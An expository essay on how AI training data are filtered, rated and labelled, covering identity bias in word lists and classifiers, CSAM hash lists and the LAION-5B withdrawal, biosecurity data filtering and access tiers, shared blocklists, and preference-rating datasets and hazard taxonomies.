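Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on five samples from a 2024 crawl, each of about 103,000 English documents. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The toxicity classifiers and a list of slurs removed under 1%, and the C4 list removed 1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the group of people. Two quality classifiers, which they built to imitate GPT-3's method, removed 11% to 45%.

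The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Pornography explains part of the gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. The quality classifiers, by contrast, removed more mentions of men. They were also poor at removing toxic text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences.

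These counts cover only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, widened the search to general mentions of gender and regional origin, and asked people whether they agreed with the filters. The study, from June 2026, used 102,727 documents from the same crawl and tested four filters:

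- **C4's word list**, with its sexual vocabulary.
- **A list of slurs** derived from Hatebase, a database of hate speech.
- **Dolma's toxicity classifier**, trained on the Jigsaw comments.
- **HateBERT**, a language model that had further training on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

It also tested three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. Guardrails are classifiers that screen what users send to a finished model and what the model answers.

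Together, the filters flagged 72,659 sentences. The guardrails agreed with C4's word list more than with any other filter. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.50 between the C4 list and the guardrails, while the other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Some text that a word list keeps out of training may therefore also be blocked by a guardrail when a user or a model writes it.

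The researchers also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of these as unsafe. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe classifications were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters was designed to detect.

Two linguistics undergraduates interning with the research team then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also explain what harm might come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. Dolma's classifier was the only filter to flag a sentence describing how a clinician scrapes a wart to examine it. A student wanted to keep that sentence because people with warts might need the information. Practical information was the most common reason for keeping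 a sentence (76 cases), followed by political viewpoints (54).

The 88.5% figure can't be taken as the filters' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample contains more hard cases than ordinary flagged text does. The annotators were also only two students from one discipline. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46, usually considered moderate. Some of their reasons conflict. They wanted to keep an escort advertisement so that sex workers would remain visible, but to remove other sexual advertisements for treating sex workers as commodities. The paper describes the annotation as a first pass. It is still good evidence that careful readers can disagree with a filter over many sentences, many of them useful.

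The study's findings about identity need more caution because the rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among those sentences, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender), and 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the list removes more of the text about a group. For example, if the list flags eight of 1,000 sentences about one group and other filters flag two different ones, the list's rate is 80%. If the list flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about another group and other filters flag 50 different ones, its rate is only 50%, although it has removed about six times as many sentences.

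The published numbers also have a problem. If every sentence in the set tripped at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group should add up to at least 100%, but for sentences mentioning cisgender people they add up to about 77%.

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but its tables do not support this. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 23.0% of those mentioning cisgender people, and the slur list also flagged the transgender group less often. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Figures that extreme may come from a batch of very similar pages. The finding that the C4 list removes more text about women is better supported, because Stranisci and Hardmeier also found this when they counted all mentions.

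### African American Language and queer slang

Filters can remove text written in a group's own variety of a language, as well as text about the group. Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. They used a classifier that estimates from a text's wording how likely it is to be in that variety. By the classifier's count, C4's word list cut the number of such documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, compared with about 8% for documents in general. Such documents made up 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold difference.

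The researchers also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave higher scores to the mainstream texts. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so a classifier that scores encyclopedic prose highly does not necessarily penalise African American Language.

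These results depend on an unreliable detector. When three native speakers of African American Language read a sample of the C4 texts it had selected, they often found no features of the variety. Its most confident choices were the least accurate. Only 23% of the texts it rated at least 90% likely to be in the variety contained such features, and many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of 16 filters used web texts that the detector rated at least 80% likely, so some of the low scores may have been correct. Deas and colleagues also tried the filters on speech transcripts, tweets and song lyrics from sources more reliably known to contain the variety, but did not compare them with mainstream texts of the same kinds. The direction of the bias is plausible and fits earlier research, but its size is uncertain.

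Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, had people check every sentence in their dataset of queer slang. They automatically gathered nearly 198,000 candidate sentences from Reddit posts, podcasts and film and television subtitles, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to pick out those that seemed to use a term in its slang sense. Annotators then read 5,973 of these and kept 3,405 that used the slang as defined and that they judged harmless. Thirty-three volunteers checked a sample of the annotations and mostly agreed with them. At a cut-off of 0.5, Dolma's classifier wrongly labelled 7.8% of the harmless sentences toxic, and a version of HateBERT wrongly labelled 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs caused many of the errors, and so did phrases such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family".

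The team then asked which of Dolma's filters might explain why a model trained on the corpus predicts some slang poorly. For each term, it compared the model's prediction error with the average toxicity and quality scores of the sentences containing the term. The error was higher for terms with lower quality scores but had no significant relationship with toxicity scores. Veloso and colleagues suggest that quality filters may do more than toxicity filters to keep queer slang out of training data.

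That would make sense because quality filters remove much more text. But the evidence is a correlation across slang terms, and the researchers did not count how many sentences each filter deleted. Rare or unconventional wording could both lower a sentence's quality score and make it harder to predict, even if the filter removed nothing. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the quality filter and compare the results.

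### The case for filtering and the price of changing it

Unfiltered web text is poor training material because it contains menus, cookie notices, gibberish and pages written to deceive search engines. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to compare data choices, and found that each main stage of FineWeb's pipeline raised the average test score. The educational filter raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%. It also reduced the computing needed for training. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered dataset, reached about 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best open corpus needed 300 billion.

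Filters also remove text that few people would want a model to imitate. In the C4 study, the native speakers judged a smaller share of texts inappropriate or stereotyping after the word list was applied, but more than a quarter of the remaining texts still seemed inappropriate to them. They agreed very little on which texts these were. Dropping the list would restore documents in African American Language, but it would also let in more text that some of its speakers find demeaning.

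Loosening a quality filter involves a similar trade-off. A model trained on FineWeb predicts tweets in African American English and ordinary Reddit posts better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, but it also better predicts posts from 4chan and the far-right network Gab. Lowering FineWeb-Edu's cut-off from 3 to 2 would quadruple the text and probably lower a model's scores on school-style tests. Those tests make the trade-off look worse than it is, since a model trained on text selected for school knowledge will naturally do well on them. Deas and colleagues note that the benchmarks developers use to choose filters are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer who kept more of it would see little improvement in the scores.

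Better classifiers would take computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. Scoring all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 80,000 for the team's test models. If a toxicity classifier that took context into account needed about as much computing time, a large developer could easily use it in place of a word list. Builders could also make up for stricter or more careful filtering by starting with more raw text. Dolma drew on only 25 of the 97 crawls then available, partly to save storage and computing. People's time is scarcer than computing time. Soldaini and colleagues say that nobody can inspect a corpus of Dolma's size in full, and even the small audits described here needed speakers of the language variety in question, who often disagreed.

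Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often a filter flags text about different groups, and consult members of those groups about how a corpus represents them. Baack and colleagues ask builders to justify every filtering step and release the code. Most developers are instead disclosing less. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent ones usually describe filtering in general terms and rarely include the scripts. Google's report on its Gemma model, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" without specifying them. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased filter on the sentence about warts, as they can with Dolma's classifier.

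Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering for African American Language, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online, while song lyrics and marketing copy that imitates the language are easy to find. Builders could add recorded conversations, but the researchers warn that collecting them without the speakers' consent would create privacy risks for the people the data was meant to represent.

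## How illegal and dangerous material is excluded

US law makes it a crime to view or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so outsiders cannot inspect it to check a filter's decisions. They can check a quality filter if they have a copy of it, because anyone may lawfully read the text it removes. To find CSAM, builders of image datasets can use hash lists, which let a program recognise known illegal files without anyone opening them.

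### How hash lists work

A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file. An exact hash matches only identical files, so a resized copy of a listed image will not match. Perceptual hashes also match images with small changes. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. To clean a dataset, its builder computes a hash for every image, compares the results with the list and removes the matches. This method finds only images that someone has already reported and assessed, or close copies.

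Three nonprofits maintain the main lists discussed here. Assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain examine each image, and if they classify it as criminal, software adds its hash to the list. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the list holds 3,224,085 hashes, which IWF shares with member companies, police and other trusted partners. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs Project Arachnid, which searches the web for abuse images and has sent nearly 50 million removal notices since 2017. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains an American list and distributes IWF's PhotoDNA hashes.

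Outsiders cannot inspect the entries because a hash does not show what is in the image, and viewing the image is usually illegal. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, and IWF's analysts work under an agreement with British prosecutors. IWF is also a private body, so freedom-of-information law does not apply to it, as Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation* notes.

The best evidence of a list's accuracy comes from an audit that NCMEC commissioned. Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates content for large firms, sent nine moderators to NCMEC's secure facility, where they reviewed all 538,922 images and videos behind the list twice. NCMEC trained them on its systems but did not direct their work. They disputed whether 59 of the files, about one in 9,000, met the federal definition of child pornography, and NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. Wrong entries therefore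 seem rare on this list, but the audit did not measure how much illegal material the list misses or cover IWF's or C3P's entries.

### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned links to images that it had drawn from Common Crawl. Stability AI funded the work, and developers used parts of the dataset to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. LAION had filtered the links for illegal content, but 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes a 2021 message in which its lead engineer said there was "no guarantee" that the filters had caught everything. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they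 had removed it.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, carried out the investigation that led to the withdrawal. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used PhotoDNA to check links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. C3P, which can lawfully view such images, verified the matches, and Thiel then searched the dataset for similar pictures. This produced 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside parties validated 1,008. Thiel called the result a significant undercount, because the hash lists were incomplete, many images had gone offline and the classifier made mistakes.

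LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

Over the following months, LAION obtained hashes from IWF, C3P and Thiel. It compared them with exact hashes of the dataset's images, which it already had from a 2023 study of how attackers might tamper with training data. IWF's 2.2 million hashes matched 18 links, C3P's 14 million matched 1,129, and Thiel's 3,114 matched 1,714. LAION counted 2,236 matching links in total, so some evidently matched more than one list. Checking against IWF's list alone would have found less than 1% of them.

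LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes higher estimates. But it is an upper bound only for images the three sources had already identified. New images would not have matched, and neither would altered copies whose own hashes were not listed.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. It removed about 65 million links from the first because their images scored above 0.95 on its classifier for unsafe content and their captions matched a keyword filter. It removed 176 million links from the second, using a cut-off of 0.45, to exclude most pornography. LAION's staff chose both cut-offs. For every link that matched a hash list, they removed roughly 29,000 others from the first version using their own classifier and keywords. The extra removals also hide the matched links, which anyone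 could have found by comparing the new version with an old copy if LAION had removed nothing else.

LAION could not recall the copies that others had downloaded. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data. Holders could use the new release to identify the links to delete from their copies, but doing so was voluntary.

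The cleaned release did not change models already trained on the original. Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. It stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the re-release, when Runway, the company that had posted it, removed it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, though a researcher had asked days earlier why the model was still available. Thiel praised LAION's improvements and called for the withdrawal of other "tainted models". He thought the abuse images probably had some influence on what these models can do, but it is unclear how much, since a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult pornography.

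### Filtering text about biological threats

Text that could help someone make a biological weapon is harder to define. Much of it is ordinary science that is legal to publish and useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such text from pretraining data would keep a model from gaining this knowledge, even if someone later tried to train it on the missing material. This resistance to later training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

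The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents collected by the makers of WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge. It treated any training document with two or more of these terms as suspect. The strict filter removed every suspect document, 8.42% of the main pretraining corpus. For the last stage of pretraining, the team also tried a looser filter, which removed a suspect document only if a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples also flagged it. This nearly halved the share removed at that stage, from 9.36% to 4.96%.

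The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with WMDP's biology questions, which are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

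The team detected no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension in the filtered models. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their general tests because those subjects overlap with the removed material. They therefore did not measure how much legitimate knowledge of viruses the models had lost, and the result doesn't show that filtering is harmless to medicine.

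Filtering held up much better against further training than safeguards added afterwards. It still held after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, whereas researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the excluded information when it appeared in a prompt. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, helped with this, though no defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who could find those documents with a search tool could also read them without the model.

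The experiment is good evidence that filtering can remove factual knowledge using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It did not test whether a model could help someone carry out laboratory work, and it covered only biology, although the team expects the method to work for other subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none of the leading developers that said they filtered out harmful text had published comparable details.

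### Access tiers for biological data

Some models learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of ordinary text. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which of these data are dangerous, so some guess and leave out data on viruses. Leaving data out of one model also has limited effect if the data stay public. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, but Pannu and other researchers improved its predictions by training it further on the missing kind of data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such further training better, though the two experiments used very different models and tests.

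Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a group that includes Pannu, therefore propose controlling the most worrying data before developers can get them. Their scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access |
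| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread, change hosts or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Pre-screening |

Most biological data would stay at level 0. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Pannu, puts the share that the scheme would restrict at about 1%. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their code on the data in a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check.

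The scientist leading a project would decide its level before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the most worrying types of experiment would go to a new Pathogen Data Board. Congress would create this board as an independent body of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules, and scientists could appeal to a separate independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to run the system permanently, because they think a funder is poorly placed to judge the risks of work it pays for. They also say that NIH committees controlling access to genetic data can take months to decide, and that their decisions are hard to appeal. But if Congress is slow to act, they would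 have the NIH write the first version of the rules.

The rules would cover only newly created data and bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. The levels rest partly on the untested assumption that measurements of what a virus does are riskier than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to revise the levels.

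Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a related paper in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), prompted a reply, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). The reply suggests that the rules might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations in the COVID-19 virus affected its entry into cells and escape from antibodies. The scheme partly addresses this by lifting restrictions for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Someone would still have to declare the exception quickly, and in the first weeks it may not be clear that an outbreak is significant.

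Two other proposals have different aims. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply tiers to the finished tools and check who uses them. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access to American biological data partly to make scattered datasets easier to combine.

### Do shared lists create content cartels?

Hash lists and a national board would both let one body decide what many developers leave out. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Douek (2020) criticised similar arrangements among social media companies. Douek defines a content cartel as an agreement between platforms to remove material together without adequate oversight. The main example is a database of terrorist content that large platforms set up after 2016. When Douek wrote, outsiders could not see what was in it or who had added an item, and there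 was no established independent process for challenging an entry. If one company wrongly added an image, many others were likely to remove it too, and each could point to the shared database when someone complained. A common list can also make one company's decision look like one that several companies reached independently.

Even lists of abuse images have had such errors. In 2008 IWF added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the country could no longer edit any Wikipedia page. Douek also cites a 2013 human rights audit that found IWF's appeals process and independent inspections were not robust enough.

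Douek takes seriously the usual reply that small companies cannot do this work alone. YouTube spent more than $100 million on technology to recognise copyrighted material. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, had so much trouble with Islamic State propaganda that one option was to remove everything in Arabic. Joining the shared database gave him a less drastic solution. Douek therefore accepts independently overseen cooperation when the material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when most companies could not build the necessary tools themselves.

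For child abuse images, the reply is stronger for datasets than for social media. A small developer could not compile a hash list however much it spent, because it would have to collect and view the images. LAION's own filters had failed to catch such images. A mistaken entry in the list also does little damage, since losing one image hardly affects a dataset of billions. But mistakes are harder to discover, because the owner of an image dropped from a dataset would probably never know, whereas a user whose post disappears from a platform can notice and complain.

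Douek's criticism applies better to what LAION added to the lists. LAION urges every laboratory still using LAION-5B to switch to the cleaned release. Laboratories that switch will remove the 2,236 matched links, but they will also adopt LAION's cut-offs, which exclude tens of millions of other images, most of them presumably legal. LAION did publish the cut-offs and the number of matches from each source, so outsiders can tell which removals rest on its own judgement.

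The case for a secret shared list is much weaker for biology. Reasonable scientists can disagree about which text or data are dangerous, and the *Deep Ignorance* word list flagged many documents that a more careful classifier cleared. If other developers copied that list without the classifier, they would all lose the same useful documents. They also have less need to copy it, because a modest laboratory could build and test its own version. The team's filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and it released its code.

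Small developers are more likely to lack biosecurity expertise than computing power. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would supply some of that expertise. It would also answer part of Douek's criticism, because the rules would have a named author and scientists could appeal. Every American laboratory would still have to follow the board's rules, including any mistaken ones. Publishing the rules in detail would help scientists find the mistakes, but it could also show malicious readers which data are worth seeking.

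## How shared labels and ratings are made

Developers use word lists and hash lists to decide which items a model learns from, and ratings to change how it answers. Usually, people compare several answers to the same prompt (a user's message). The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Good comparisons are expensive and companies often keep theirs private, so outside researchers depend on a few public sets.

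*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project, organised with LAION, in which volunteers wrote both sides of chatbot conversations and ranked the replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid people to talk to language models, partly about their values and local controversies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset Meta built with hired annotators.

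| | OpenAssistant | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Over 13,500 volunteers | 1,500 paid participants | 3,603 paid annotators |
| Origin | Worldwide, mostly writing in English or Spanish | Born in 75 countries, all English speakers | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Size | 461,292 quality ratings | 68,371 scored answers | 233,319 comparisons |
| Source of the answers | Volunteers | 21 language models | One model, Llama 3.3 |
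| Basis for judging | The project's guidelines | Own opinion | Own opinion |

### Instructions and recruitment

OpenAssistant's organisers told volunteers to set personal beliefs aside and rank replies by how well they followed the guidelines, with accuracy and helpfulness first. But the guidelines contained many judgements of their own. If a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the reply had to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting any of them as its own. Volunteers were supposed to mark down a reply that took a side, even if they thought that side was plainly right. Moderators could delete any message, or everything a user had written, at their discretion. Contributors also earned points when others ranked their replies highly, which rewarded them for writing what the majority liked.

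Kirk and colleagues didn't tell participants what makes a good answer, and had them rate answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Meta's annotators also had to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. But Meta's researchers influenced what annotators gave opinions about by having Llama write a set of standard prompts and telling it to avoid politics, hate speech, health and human rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but only the standard prompts went to many people. Disagreement is easiest to measure on the 2,582 prompts with ten or more raters, but these prompts therefore largely avoid the subjects on which people disagree most.

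Recruitment determines whose opinions a dataset can contain. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of OpenAssistant's annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. These figures appear to come from a survey of 270 people on the project's chat server. Spanish is prominent in the dataset because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples of 300 to census data on age, gender and ethnicity, but the participants as a whole still skew white, Western and educated.

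Meta's vendor paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, but this did not produce a representative group. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, even those rating answers in Hindi, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff checked written explanations in English. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

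### The answers on offer

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if the model offers only secular replies, the ratings cannot show this difference in preferences.

The researchers measured this gap with two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. When models wrote four independent answers to an everyday prompt, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. When the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figures rose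 to 60% and 53%.

The gap also limits what a model can learn. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the most traditional answer to each PRISM prompt from the dataset's own answers, then trained a small Llama model to prefer those picks. The trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the more varied answers raised this to 81%. The experiment shows that a wider choice of answers makes a given preference much easier to learn. It does not show that the model learned what traditional people want, because GPT-4o both picked the answers and graded the result.

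In Community Alignment, annotators chose among answers generated to reflect "diverse values", with one default answer added in the first round. Llama wrote every answer, so the range of values in its answers limited what annotators could choose.

### Merging disagreements

When several people rate the same item, the pool's builders have to decide what to record. OpenAssistant used a voting method called ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer each one. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, everyone prefers A and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B. The merged order is A, B, C, which doesn't show that the third person preferred B to A.

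Merging several people's ratings into one label stops one careless rater from deciding it. ToxicChat, a public test set of messages to chatbots, uses a majority vote for this reason. But a majority vote discards considered objections along with mistakes. If seven outsiders find a joke about a minority acceptable and three members of that minority find it demeaning, the joke is labeled acceptable.

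| Method | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable |
| Full distribution | 70% acceptable, 30% demeaning |
| Distribution by group | Outsiders: 7 of 7 acceptable; members: 3 of 3 demeaning |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% acceptable, 50% demeaning |
| Weight by population, if the minority is 5% | 95% acceptable, 5% demeaning |

The full distribution of ratings shows that raters disagreed, but not why. If three of ten raters object to a joke, for example, they might be people who dislike jokes in general. To tell, users of the dataset need to know who gave each rating, as they can with PRISM, which links every score to an anonymised profile. Even with all ten ratings, a developer who trains an ordinary reward model will probably still get one that follows the majority of seven.

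Weighting forces a choice that majority voting hides. If the members' ratings carry a combined weight w, the share recorded as demeaning is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

Because each group is unanimous, whoever sets w decides the verdict. The joke is labeled demeaning if w is above one half. A reasonable argument for a high weight is that members of the minority are more likely to know how people use such jokes against them. But three people may not speak for their group, and weighting requires the builders to decide which groups count and to ask raters for sensitive personal details. For contested items, keeping the ratings by group seems the best default, because later users can still apply any of the other rules, which they couldn't do if the dataset held only the majority's verdict.

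Even this depends on who is recruited. If the minority is 5% of the population and the builders choose ten raters at random, the chance that none belongs to the minority is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that three or more do is about 1%. Most such jokes would therefore receive ten ratings of "acceptable", leaving no disagreement to preserve.

### Differences between countries and groups

Kirk and colleagues found that the rankings of models changed depending on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings based on only 100 people varied widely between random samples.

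The researchers also simulated letting small groups choose a model for everyone. In the American data, the model that 100 white participants chose tended to suit the whole population better than the choice of 100 representative participants, but it suited non-white participants worse. No model was a majority's favourite. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or fewer answers on screen, well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers.

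Zhang and colleagues found that people within each of the five countries varied widely on the two value scales, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. Their evidence is a separate survey of 15,000 adults, 3,000 per country. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among a default Llama answer and three others selected to represent different values.

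The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday prompts hide national differences that appear in surveys about God or abortion, and Kirk and colleagues steered two-thirds of conversations towards values or controversy. The survey also found that Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time and Indians only 35%, but the main analysis leaves this difference out. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers and would have unbalanced the options. The exclusion also affects their estimate that models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences, and it probably makes the models look less suitable than they are.

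The survey means that it isn't enough for builders to recruit equally from each country. If people in every country disagree in the same way, a majority vote can overrule the same minority in all of them.

### Hazard taxonomies

Safety labels need a list of defined hazards, which builders often take from someone else. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of 12 hazards that MLCommons wrote for testing chatbots and hopes will become an international standard. A working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's authors include staff of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm, academics from Stanford and Oxford, and someone from the European Commission's AI Office. None lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology.

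The group's definitions decide many disputed cases before an annotator sees them. A response counts as hateful if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not if it demeans them for their profession, political affiliation or criminal record. Annotators must apply this policy whatever their own views, and they tend to mark ambiguous cases as harmless. For medical advice, they check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy, so even correct advice about a contraceptive's side effects would fail without a disclaimer.

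In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set out six categories for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard and called them a "sample taxonomy" because no standard existed. Stranisci and colleagues count fourteen categories in the third version and trace them to Meta's usage policy. At least three of these (privacy, intellectual property and indiscriminate weapons) have the same names as AILuminate hazards. Meta's staff helped to write AILuminate, so the two lists may not be independent.

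Similar categories can still have different rules. Under the original Llama Guard guidelines, a reply to someone who expressed an intent to self-harm was inappropriate unless it linked to health resources, even if the reply was "entirely supportive". AILuminate's definition would allow the same reply, because it forbids only enabling, encouraging or endorsing self-harm.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard counts politically sensitive topics as a hazard and labels cases that depend on context or policy "controversial". In the audit of filters and guardrails described earlier, political sensitivity accounted for 22.8% of the sentences that Qwen3Guard flagged after every filter had passed them. A developer who used Qwen3Guard's default categories to clean a dataset could remove political text that AILuminate's rules would allow.

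Developers can change a taxonomy when they reuse it. Llama Guard's categories are part of its instructions, so a user can substitute others without retraining the model. Developers can also apply their own labels to reused data. To train Llama Guard, Meta took prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, generated new answers with Llama and had its own staff label the 13,997 resulting items. Anthropic's data therefore influenced which subjects the training set covered, but Meta decided what counted as unsafe. In contrast, *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses PRISM's individual ratings to study how to fit models to particular users, which would have been impossible if Kirk and colleagues had released only averages.

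### Labels written by a model

Human ratings are expensive, so many builders have a model do the rating. For the dataset UltraFeedback, the builders collected answers from several language models and used GPT-4 to judge which were better. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to favour some kinds of answer, and its ratings reflected that training. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback rewards a new model for answers like those GPT-4 rated higher. OpenAI's standards can spread this way to companies that have no agreement with OpenAI and have never seen its guidelines. Meta's standards could spread similarly through FineWeb-Edu, which relies on Llama's ratings.

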